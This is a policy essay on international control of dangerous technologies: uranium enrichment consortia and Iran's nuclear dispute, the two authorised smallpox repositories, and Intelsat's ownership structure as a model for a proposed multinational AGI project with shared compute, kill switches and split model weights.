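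Urenco's technology leaked through a subcontractor. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Two years later he spent about two weeks at the Almelo plant translating secret German design documents into Dutch. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and supplier names, and took charge of the country's enrichment programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

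Khan saw the German documents because Dutch engineers needed them in Dutch, so the partners' sharing of technology contributed directly to the theft. A purely national project would also have had subcontractors, though, and one of them might have employed a spy. Urenco's owners later became more careful. When the company built a plant in the United States, and when France bought its centrifuges, the governments signed treaties that let the operators run the machines without learning how to make them.

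### Eurodif and Iran's missing fuel

France kept the technology to itself in Eurodif, a company founded in 1973. Belgium, Italy and Spain helped pay for a plant in southern France and bought a share of its output. Iran joined in 1975, taking over a share Sweden had given up. The Shah's government lent about $1 billion for construction and later paid about $180 million more for the right to a tenth of the plant's production.

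After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear programme, stopped paying Eurodif and asked for its loan back. When it later revived the programme and requested enriched uranium, France refused, arguing that the contract was no longer in force. The two governments settled in 1991. France repaid about $1.6 billion in total and Iran kept an indirect shareholding in Eurodif, but Iran never received any enriched uranium.

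Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home. Their own government's cancellations weaken the complaint. But whoever was at fault in 1979, a government choosing between its own plant and a promise of foreign supply can see that a change of regime could end deliveries.

The IAEA's experts judged Eurodif a success because it supplied its partners while enriching in only one country, which limited the risk of diversion, secret parallel plants and the spread of technology. They were right about the plant itself, since Iran learned nothing useful from owning part of it. But Iran began a secret enrichment programme in the mid-1980s, during the dispute with France. Eurodif's refusal to supply it gave it a motive, or at least an excuse, and it was able to pursue the programme by buying designs from Khan's network, based on technology that Khan had taken from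 Urenco.

### The 2005 report and the right to enrich

In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, proposed restricting enrichment to plants under multinational control, which would have revived a large part of the 1946 design. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed instead that suppliers refuse enrichment equipment to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) attributes the debate to a fear that more and more countries would acquire the technology, and notes that some states without nuclear weapons shared that fear.

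ElBaradei appointed the expert group that June, with members IAEA records show came from 26 countries. They compared three kinds of arrangement with ordinary national plants under inspection:

1. guarantees of supply, without any share in a plant;
2. the conversion of existing national plants to multinational ownership;
3. new plants built jointly.

The experts thought the market already assured supply for most buyers. One nuclear power plant in Finland had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies within two years. A country that feared being refused for political reasons might need more assurance. Enrichment companies could promise to serve any state that had given up building its own plant if its usual supplier was unwilling to deliver. Governments could jointly back that promise, or the IAEA could act as guarantor.

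Each version of the guarantee had a weakness. Somebody would have to pay for idle capacity, and a buyer might doubt that suppliers from a few friendly countries were independent of one another. An IAEA guarantee would look more neutral, but the agency's governing board would have to approve it. The experts wanted guarantees free of political constraints, but they also expected the IAEA to help only states "in good standing", and governments on the board could dispute whether a state qualified.

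The main political objection came from countries without nuclear weapons. They had already given up the bomb, and many of them felt that accepting the new proposals would mean also giving up part of their right to peaceful nuclear energy under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As with weapons, the restriction would apply only to countries that did not already have the technology, while those with enrichment plants would keep them and become the permanent suppliers. Argentina, which had its own enrichment technology, responded to the expert report in *Multilateral nuclear fuel cycle arrangements* (2005), which it submitted to that year's conference on the treaty.

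Defenders of the proposals could reply that the treaty does not mention enrichment, and that it ties the right to peaceful use to the promise not to make weapons. This argument supports penalties for a state that has broken its promise, but it is a much weaker reason to forbid enrichment to a state that has kept it. The experts recommended voluntary arrangements, which avoided the legal dispute but left any country free to stay out.

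### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's own guarantee was a store of low-enriched uranium, the kind that reactors use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation, offered $50 million in 2006 if others provided $100 million, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Kazakhstan provided the rest. The IAEA estimated the cost of setting up the store and running it for 20 years at $150 million.

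The IAEA's board approved the uranium bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were among six members that abstained, although the decision stated that countries kept their right to build their own plants. The last shipment arrived in December 2019 at a metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan, bringing the total to 90 tonnes. The IAEA estimates that this is typically enough for one full load of a 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three partial refuellings.

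A state can ask for the uranium only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted supply to a power plant and it cannot buy elsewhere. It must have an agreement that puts all its nuclear material under IAEA inspection. The agency must have found no diversion of declared material in its latest annual findings, and its board must not be considering any problem with inspections in that country. The buyer must pay the full cost of refilling the bank. It may use the uranium only for power reactor fuel, and may not enrich it further or pass it on without the agency's consent.

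The director general decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the board informed. The board approved the conditions in advance, so it does not have to vote on each request. This makes the promise more credible than the one the 2005 experts imagined. Board members still have some influence, because a country becomes ineligible while they are examining its record. Using the uranium also requires a route out of landlocked Kazakhstan and a factory willing to turn it into fuel.

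The experts had expected a guarantee to require states to renounce enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. The bank requires neither, probably because many IAEA members would have rejected a stricter version. The agency's secretariat said the bank was "designed to be used rarely", and no state appears to have drawn on it yet. That may be because the market works, or because countries worried about political pressure do not expect to qualify.

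| | Urenco | Eurodif | IAEA fuel bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where enrichment takes place | In all three partner countries, and in the United States | In France | Nowhere; it only stores uranium |
| What participants get | Ownership, output and a say over technology | A share of the output | A last chance to buy fuel |
| Limit on national enrichment | Partners must agree on transfers of joint technology | None, but partners do not receive the technology | None |
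| Main weakness | Khan stole the designs | The host country can refuse to deliver | It is small and covers few situations |

### Iran and the Security Council

Iran is the hardest case, because it had lost confidence in foreign supply and had concealed its nuclear programme. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors visited the plant in February 2003 and, over the next months, uncovered undeclared nuclear work going back to the 1980s.

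The IAEA's board decides when to report a violator to the Security Council. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and reported the case in February 2006. The delay was partly deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment while they negotiated. In July 2006 the council ordered Iran to stop enriching. It imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after Iran's enrichment plant became public, but Iran continued to enrich.

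In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. It could still enrich some uranium, but the limits were meant to ensure that it would need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. The agreement also addressed the veto, which Baruch had fought over in 1946. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018. Iran gradually abandoned the limits, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above the level used in power reactors.

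Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned the next month. As permanent members of the Security Council, Russia and China could normally have vetoed such a decision. The procedure prevented that but could not force them to apply the sanctions, which they refused to recognise.

### The consortium proposed in 2025

The United States and Iran discussed shared enrichment again during talks in the spring of 2025. Press reports described a regional consortium in which Iran might own a plant together with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others. In 2005, Iran's president had already offered foreign companies a part in Iranian enrichment, and in 2007 Saudi Arabia had suggested a regional plant in a neutral country.

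Iran and the United States disagreed about where the plant should be. If it were in Iran, foreign staff could watch for diversion, but Iran could expel them and run the plant alone, a danger the IAEA's experts had described in 2005. Iran would be in the same position as in Eurodif if the plant were elsewhere. An American proposal at the end of May reportedly let Iran enrich at a low level for a time, though Trump said publicly that the United States would allow no enrichment. Iranian officials said that a consortium could supplement their own plants but not replace them.

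Iran already relies on foreign fuel for its only working power reactor, at Bushehr. Russia built the plant, supplies its fuel and takes back the spent fuel. Russia had its own reasons to keep the contract going, and Iran had better relations with Moscow than with Paris or Washington. Even so, Russia delayed the first delivery for months in 2007, officially over payments. Bushehr suggests that a promise of supply is most credible when the supplier profits from keeping it and has no serious quarrel with the buyer. A consortium meant to restrain Iran would not have met the second condition.

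It is also unclear whether any guarantee would have been enough. The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran ran an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. A reliable fuel supply can satisfy a government that wants electricity, but not one that wants the option of building a bomb. Iran may have wanted both, and the record of the talks does not show which mattered more.

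### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, but did not yet report it to the Security Council. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but cancelled when Israel began bombing Iran that day. American aircraft later joined the 12-day campaign. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

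Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since. Its parliament voted within days of the bombing to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. In Cairo that September, the agency and Iran agreed on how to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the agreement after the UN sanctions returned and the agency's board passed another critical resolution.

At their last count, inspectors found that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) calls this a short technical step from weapons grade and reports that IAEA director general Rafael Grossi believes it could supply as many as ten bombs. Agency guidelines require a check on such material every month, but by November 2026 nobody outside Iran had verified it for 17 months. If inspectors return after such a long gap and find less than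 they expect, they may be unable to tell whether the missing material is under rubble or in a hidden store.

The Isfahan plant presents a similar problem. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, though diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets of the attack. Without the attack, inspectors would probably have known the location by the evening of 13 June.

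Supporters of the strikes can reasonably answer that Iran's stock had grown even though inspectors measured it regularly. Inspections that led to no action did not stop Iran from enriching uranium, whereas bombing put its known plants out of operation in less than two weeks. Inspection had also deteriorated before the war, because Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and later removed some of the agency's cameras. The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran would need to make a bomb, since it would have to repair or replace its plants, but nobody outside Iran can now say by how much. A small surviving plant and the missing uranium could make the delay much shorter than the damage suggests.

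The attack also worsened the trade-off between transparency and security, and gave Iran a stronger argument for secrecy. Iran wrote to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect confidential data. The reward suggests that the United States, too, lacks some of the information that inspectors used to collect. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador to the agency said blaming his country for the interruption confused cause and effect. Iran is a party to the dispute and Press TV is its state broadcaster, but any government in Iran's position would worry about showing inspectors what had survived.

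### The position at the end of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a wider war that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that the strikes hit nuclear facilities, among other places. After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June that gave them 60 days to settle the nuclear question. Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. A later US president could therefore have withdrawn the waivers after Iran had given up enriched uranium that was difficult to recover. The 60 days ended on 17 August without an agreement.

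In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspection could not go ahead under the threat of further attacks, but that it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed. The agency replied that it was ready to return at short notice and suggested gradual steps. Its inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. At the board's meeting on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out.

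Iran has sent Washington a nuclear proposal through Qatar, to be discussed only after the United States meets seven demands, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) quotes the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying in early December that confidence-building measures might be enough to start technical talks on those demands. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad as part of a deal.

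American policy towards Saudi Arabia has made the exclusion harder to defend as a general rule. In July 2026, during the conflict with Iran, the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the kingdom. According to Associated Press' *Trump approves Saudi nuclear deal that could allow uranium enrichment* (2026), the agreement could allow enrichment there and is expected to last 30 years. Agence France-Presse's *US unveils civilian nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) cites a report that American companies might build the plant, but the US Energy Department did not confirm this. American operators could perhaps keep the technology secret, as Urenco does with its foreign customers, but the plant would still be in Saudi Arabia.

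The Saudi agreement could also affect the United Arab Emirates, the clearest case of a country that accepted the original bargain. In 2009 the Emirates promised the United States not to enrich uranium, and it has since built four power reactors that run on imported fuel. Its agreement allows it to ask for new terms if the United States gives another country in the Middle East a better deal.

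## Smallpox virus: two authorised laboratories

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026). Vaccination ended its natural spread in 1977, and in May 1980 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated. It is the only human disease to have been eradicated. But variola, the virus that causes smallpox, survived in laboratory freezers. Since 1984 only two laboratories have held it with WHO's approval, one in the United States and one in Russia.

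Only two laboratories may keep live variola virus or work with it. National governments own and fund them and employ their staff, so the arrangement is not quite an international monopoly. WHO authorises the laboratories, reviews their research and sends inspectors. Any stock held elsewhere is a breach whatever its purpose, as under the 1946 plan for uranium.

### From 75 laboratories to two

In the mid-1970s nobody knew how many laboratories had smallpox virus. WHO staff wrote to governments and to the directors of 823 virus laboratories, and searched medical journals for any others that had worked on it. They found 75 laboratories that had it, according to *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of WHO's history of the eradication campaign. Virologists usually kept a sample to compare with virus from suspected cases. They thought it less dangerous than some other microbes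 in the same freezer, as long as their staff were vaccinated.

In 1976 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, urged laboratories to destroy their stocks of the virus unless they needed them. By July 1977, 57 laboratories had destroyed their stocks or sent them elsewhere. Seven laboratories still had the virus at the end of 1979, and two at the end of 1983.

An accident sped up the process. In August 1978, smallpox infected two people in Birmingham, England, in an outbreak linked to a university laboratory. One of them died, and the professor who ran the laboratory killed himself. By the end of 1979, five of the eight European laboratories that still held the virus had given it up. WHO had also begun to recommend sealed cabinets, filtered air and sterilised waste for any laboratory that handled the virus. Building and testing such facilities took the Atlanta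 and Moscow laboratories more than three years each, and made little sense for a laboratory that rarely worked with the virus.

South Africa kept its samples longer because its health authorities feared that, given the country's political isolation, nobody would help them diagnose a suspected case without them. *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of the WHO history, recounts that a British virologist, Keith Dumbell, gave them copied fragments of the virus's DNA, which cannot cause infection but can be used for comparison. South Africa destroyed its stock in December 1983, with Dumbell watching.

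Other countries received similar help, a modest form of benefit sharing. The two remaining laboratories examined samples from suspected cases anywhere in the world. WHO recorded 131 such reports between 1980 and 1986, all false alarms. WHO also stored enough vaccine in Switzerland for about 300 million people, which made it easier for governments to stop producing their own.

### Who may do what today

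The authorised laboratories are at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a state research centre near Novosibirsk. Russia moved its stocks from Moscow to VECTOR in 1994, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999). Both laboratories must work at the highest level of biological containment.

An advisory committee with members from every WHO region oversees the research. In *Report on work with live variola virus*, Hutson told the National Academies on behalf of the CDC that the committee votes each year on all work with live virus. The work must benefit public health, and WHO's members must have access to any resulting drugs, vaccines or tests. In 2014 WHO reported that all the live-virus proposals approved for 2013–2014 were requests to extend existing work.

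WHO's recommendations allow other laboratories to work with parts of the genome. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* reported that in 2004 the committee proposed letting them hold fragments of up to 20 per cent of it. That share is now the limit, and the laboratories may not pass the fragments on to others or try to assemble the whole virus.

Since 2007 the Assembly has required WHO to inspect both sites every two years and to publish the reports after removing sensitive details. The inspectors are independent experts. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, they usually visit during annual maintenance, when staff have shut down and decontaminated the laboratory, because they can then enter rooms that are otherwise hard to reach. A visit at that time is useful for checking filters, freezers and locks but shows little about what the scientists do during the rest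 of the year. The inspectors also do not search either country for other stocks.

The visits have not always been on time. The dates in WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* show that inspectors visited VECTOR in February 2019 and not again until October 2023. The COVID-19 pandemic probably explains much of the gap. Inspectors returned in November 2025, despite the war in Ukraine.

### The legal force of the rules

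No treaty limits the virus to two laboratories. The World Health Assembly's smallpox resolutions are recommendations to member states. Under WHO's constitution, the Assembly can also adopt conventions, which bind the states that accept them, and regulations on certain health matters, which bind all members that do not opt out. It has never used either power to restrict who may hold variola. The International Health Regulations, which are binding, oblige a government to report a case of smallpox but don't cover any stocks of the virus it holds.

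The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is also binding, but it bans members from developing, producing or keeping germs only when the type or quantity has no peaceful justification. A third government with a small stock for drug research could therefore argue that it was complying with the convention while ignoring WHO. The convention also has no inspectorate. National law is often much stricter. In the United States, anyone who possesses the virus without official authority faces at least 25 years in prison.

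WHO cannot punish either laboratory. After inspecting the CDC, WHO (2017) said that the CDC remained responsible for the virus, and requested a plan for improvements within 30 days. If the Assembly voted to destroy the stocks, Russia and the United States could lawfully refuse.

The American withdrawal from WHO tested how much the legal position mattered. President Trump announced it in January 2025, and *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025) reported fears that it would end inspections in Atlanta and lead other countries to suspect secret weapons work. Thomas Frieden, a former director of the CDC, said that the country needed to open itself to inspection. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Three months later the CDC admitted a WHO team as usual. WHO (2026) reported that the inspectors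 found nothing that needed immediate correction and asked for a follow-up plan. One visit is limited evidence, but it suggests that the United States sees the inspections as useful to itself, perhaps because they are the easiest way to reassure Russia and other countries.

### Four decades of postponement

The two repositories were supposed to be temporary. WHO's experts recommended in 1986 that the remaining stocks be destroyed, and member states have argued about it ever since. The table draws on The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* and WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001), along with its 2003 and 2019 reports of the same title.

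| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1993 | The first date set for destruction passed |
| 1999 | The Assembly allowed "temporary retention" until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | It extended the temporary retention |
| 2007 | It asked for a major review of the research in 2010 |
| 2011 | It considered the review and put off a decision |
| 2014 | It could not agree on a timetable |
| 2024 | It endorsed continued retention |

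The 2024 decision went further than the earlier delays because the Assembly approved keeping the virus for continuing research into smallpox and mpox, a related disease. The decision is still in force. After the 2026 Assembly, WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* still listed the next review for 2029 "or sooner as needed". The latest committee report it listed was from November 2024, when the committee agreed to advise keeping the virus.

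The scientific case for keeping the virus has narrowed. By 2019, according to People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, the committee saw no need for live virus in vaccine development beyond studies it had already approved, and was divided over whether diagnostic tests required it. It still wanted live virus for developing antiviral drugs. There are no smallpox patients to try these drugs on, so tests against the live virus are the nearest substitute. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) adds that better drugs, vaccines and tests for smallpox also help against related viruses.

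Opponents reply that the vaccine comes from a different virus and that scientists already know variola's full genome. Asher notes that a review commissioned by WHO in 2010 concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, complained in its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that research projects were increasing in number when that review implied they should be ending. The two holders run the research programme and can always find another reason to continue it. Some states also object on principle to a rule that favours those who already have the virus.

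Suspicion between the holders makes destruction harder. During the 2014 debate, shortly after Russia annexed Crimea, The Independent reported doubts that either country would trust the other to destroy everything. Inspectors could watch the vials being incinerated but could not prove that none remained elsewhere. The risk of a hidden stock is a weaker reason for keeping the declared stocks than it seems, because the first patients in any resulting outbreak would supply all the virus that researchers needed. But if the declared stocks had been destroyed, drug developers would by then have lost years of preparation.

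### Forgotten vials and a secret arsenal

In 2014 staff found six vials of freeze-dried smallpox virus from the 1950s in a government laboratory in Maryland, a few miles from Washington. At least two contained virus that could still grow. The United States had therefore unknowingly broken the two-laboratory rule for some 30 years.

WHO's historians had expected something like this. Several laboratories had told WHO in good faith that they had no virus and later found some, and in 1979 forgotten samples turned up in California and Tanzania. The historians thought the danger from such vials was very small but "beyond the control of WHO or any other organization". The 1946 consultants' "red light" would make no sense for a vial, because people can lose one at the back of a freezer.

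The Soviet Union deliberately broke the rules. It had proposed the global eradication campaign in 1958 and donated much of the vaccine, and its institute in Moscow was one of the two authorised repositories. Meanwhile, other Soviet institutes were turning smallpox into a weapon, although the country had joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the weapons programme, which included VECTOR, moved to the United States in 1992 and later wrote that the military had kept tonnes of the virus ready for use. His account is the main evidence for the quantities, but President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an illegal germ weapons programme.

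WHO inspectors approved the rebuilt Moscow laboratory in 1983. Their job was to check laboratory safety, and the weapons work was done elsewhere, so they had no reason to see anything wrong. Outsiders learned about the weapons programme mainly from defectors. The case also shows why it matters who runs a monopoly, since an authorised holder can hide forbidden work more easily than a country that is supposed to have no virus. The holder already has trained staff, suitable buildings and a good explanation for both.

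### Synthesis and the limits of custody

In March 2017 an American company, Tonix, announced that a Canadian scientist had synthesised horsepox, a relative of variola, as part of a project to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) describes this as the first synthesis of any virus in their group, and as a step towards the re-emergence of smallpox. Until then, the only way to obtain variola was from an existing stock. If every other vial had gone, guards and inspections at the two authorised sites would have been nearly enough to control access to the virus, but they offer no protection against a laboratory that makes it from published information.

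Scientists had published complete sequences of the smallpox virus by 1994, so People's Health Movement is wrong to say that nobody could remake the virus if governments had destroyed the stocks in 1996. But delaying destruction did contribute to the problem. Governments had waited partly so that scientists could sequence the genome first, and destroying the stocks would not remove the published sequences.

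Control now depends more on national laws against making the virus and on DNA suppliers refusing dangerous orders, a form of supply denial. WHO has revised its recommendations on variola DNA and urges governments to write them into law. An accident or theft at the two repositories could still start an outbreak, but destroying their stocks would no longer make it impossible to bring smallpox back.

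### Why exclusion has mostly held

No third government is known to hold the virus today, and WHO achieved this with letters, advice and publicity. This probably worked mainly because variola has almost no civilian use. A country that gave up variola lost only a reference sample, which WHO could replace with harmless DNA and a diagnostic service, whereas a country that gives up uranium enrichment has to buy reactor fuel from someone else. No industry lobbied to keep the virus, and no government could plausibly say its economy needed it.

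The virus also endangers the country that holds it, because most people alive today have never been vaccinated and a leak would threaten that country first. A government planning an attack would want to vaccinate its own population, but WHO's historians pointed out that other countries would now see a return to vaccination as a sign of hostile plans. Few secret weapons programmes need such a visible precaution, although a government could vaccinate only its soldiers or accept the risk.

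These reasons explain why laboratories that hardly used the virus gave it up. They did not restrain the Soviet Union, which wanted the virus as a weapon and did not need a civilian justification. Because variola had little civilian value, fewer countries wanted to keep it and WHO had fewer to persuade, but WHO could not stop a government that was determined to cheat. If live variola became essential to a widely used mpox drug, more countries might want their own stocks, and WHO could only recommend against it.

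## Intelsat, and the proposal to copy it for AGI

In the 1960s many governments wanted communications satellites, which were expected to earn large profits from international telephone calls and television. A group of governments led by the United States founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a single worldwide satellite system. In 2026 William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposed a similar body to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

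Intelsat sold a commercial service, and rival satellites threatened its revenue rather than anyone's safety. Its history is therefore better evidence of how allies can share control of a technology than of how they can keep it from others.

### Shares, votes and the duty to consult

President Kennedy announced the plan for a global satellite system in May 1961, a month after the Soviet Union put the first man in space. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the system alone, and its allies put no substantial pressure on it to share. But the United States wanted goodwill in developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network serving only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with some directors appointed by the president, to set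 up the system with other countries.

The interim agreement of August 1964 (printed in UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966) divided an estimated cost of $200 million among the members and gave each the same share of the votes as of the costs. COMSAT, which represented the United States and managed the system, had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each. Negotiators based the shares on international telephone traffic plus domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure.

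COMSAT could pass ordinary decisions alone. For 14 listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellites, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member, COMSAT, by at least 12.5 percentage points. COMSAT therefore needed partners with a combined 12.5 points, and the other members could pass nothing without it. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 points, so at least one European member had to agree. If the committee failed to settle certain urgent matters within 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply without Europe. Members that joined later could hold at most 17 per cent in total, which kept the American share just above half.

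The agreement's preamble set out the aim of "a single global commercial communications satellite system", but no article forbade members from launching their own. Forethought still treats regional systems as ruled out in these years. American control of rockets probably mattered more than the agreement's wording. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. Contractors had to share inventions they made for Intelsat with all members free of charge, except those concerning rockets.

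Intelsat built its system quickly, launching its first satellite in April 1965 and reaching every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The United States had won favourable terms in 1964 partly by promising to renegotiate them. In the talks, which began in 1969, Kuwait's delegation objected that if investment followed use, fewer than ten countries would control over two-thirds of the shares, according to the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), in force from February 1973, kept shares tied to use but gave every country one vote in a new Assembly. On the Board of Governors, which ran the system, no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Substantive decisions needed the support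 of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors but three. A member with 40 per cent could block the first route but not the second, so no member had a guaranteed veto any longer. COMSAT had to hand over management within six years.

American dominance then declined as other countries used the satellites more. By the mid-1980s COMSAT had 24 per cent of the Board's votes, according to *The New Cable-TV Act*. By 1996 its investment share had fallen to 19 per cent, still the largest, according to GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004) reports that Intelsat had 148 member countries by 2001.

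Under Article XIV of the 1971 agreement, a member planning a separate international system had to give the Assembly the details and consult it first, to ensure that the system was technically compatible with Intelsat's and would avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The Assembly had six months to reply and could only make recommendations. It could expel a member that broke the agreement, but a member that consulted the Assembly and then ignored its recommendations had arguably not broken it. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt.

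### How the exclusivity ended

*Telecommunications* (Hecker 2005), testimony to Congress, describes Intelsat as "created as an international monopoly" and as the only wholesale provider of some global satellite services until the early 1980s. Intelsat was never a full monopoly in the sense of the 1946 plan, because rival systems were not unlawful in themselves. The Soviet Union launched one, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small.

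Satellites became cheaper and demand grew, until private companies could afford global systems. Several applied for American licences in 1983. In *Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems*, Reagan (1984) determined that separate systems were "required in the national interest", and added that the United States would consult Intelsat about them as the agreement required. The first competitor, PanAmSat, began launching satellites in 1988. Undersea fibre-optic cables then took over much of the telephone traffic.

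The new companies complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. Its owners were mostly state telephone companies, many of which also decided who could sell satellite services in their countries. Intelsat's decision-makers thought by then that an intergovernmental body moved too slowly to compete, and in 1999 they announced that Intelsat would become a private company. In 2000 Congress made privatisation a condition of Intelsat's American licences. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a company registered in Bermuda.

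The United States had therefore ended the monopoly it founded without breaking the agreement. Poorer members had the most to lose, because Intelsat had to charge every user the same rate for the same service. Once the Cold War was over, the United States had less reason to keep the monopoly for the sake of their goodwill.

The duty to consult suited a commercial service but would be far too weak for a dangerous technology, because a government could describe its plans, receive an unfavourable recommendation and go ahead anyway. MacAskill's version for AGI would replace consultation with a prohibition.

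### The proposed institution

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains MacAskill's summary of the plan and a draft treaty in plain English. The project would have nine founding members. Five, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence with one another. The other four, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, play essential roles in the semiconductor industry. Other countries and large companies could buy in later.

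Members would promise not to train an AI model with more than 10^27 FLOP, or arithmetic operations, unless the project approved. They would also accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The project could change the limit, because better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing. The draft treaty permits some large training runs outside the project under licence, whereas in the summary, members would ban all frontier runs outside it.

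The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but the project would have a large enough lead to slow down or stop at dangerous moments without being overtaken.

Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. This resembles the strategic balance of 1946, but MacAskill adds kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use if the United States seized the data centres once they had produced AGI. If each leader could act alone, New Zealand could stop a project in which it had hardly any votes. The switches would also have to keep working after American troops or officials took over the data centres, which is hard to guarantee.

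The project would need to protect the model weights separately, because anyone who copies these numbers, which make up a trained model, has the model. It would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that they could be decrypted only if two-thirds agreed. Mathematical methods for splitting a secret this way already exist. But a data centre needs usable weights to run a model, so dividing them would protect a stored copy better than one in daily use on American soil.

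A country that did not join could be "in good standing" if it had verifiably not exceeded the training limit without permission and had not attacked members. It would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The project would cut all other non-members off from AI-related trade. The draft does not explain how anyone would verify that a country had kept to the limit, or what the project would do if losing trade did not stop a violator.

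### What Washington could decide alone

The United States would get 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would get 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half in proportion to population. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals could not vote their shares.

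Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 points out of 100, could pass or block them alone. The other founders would average less than two points each, and a small founder might not reach the 1 per cent of investment required for a seat on the board.

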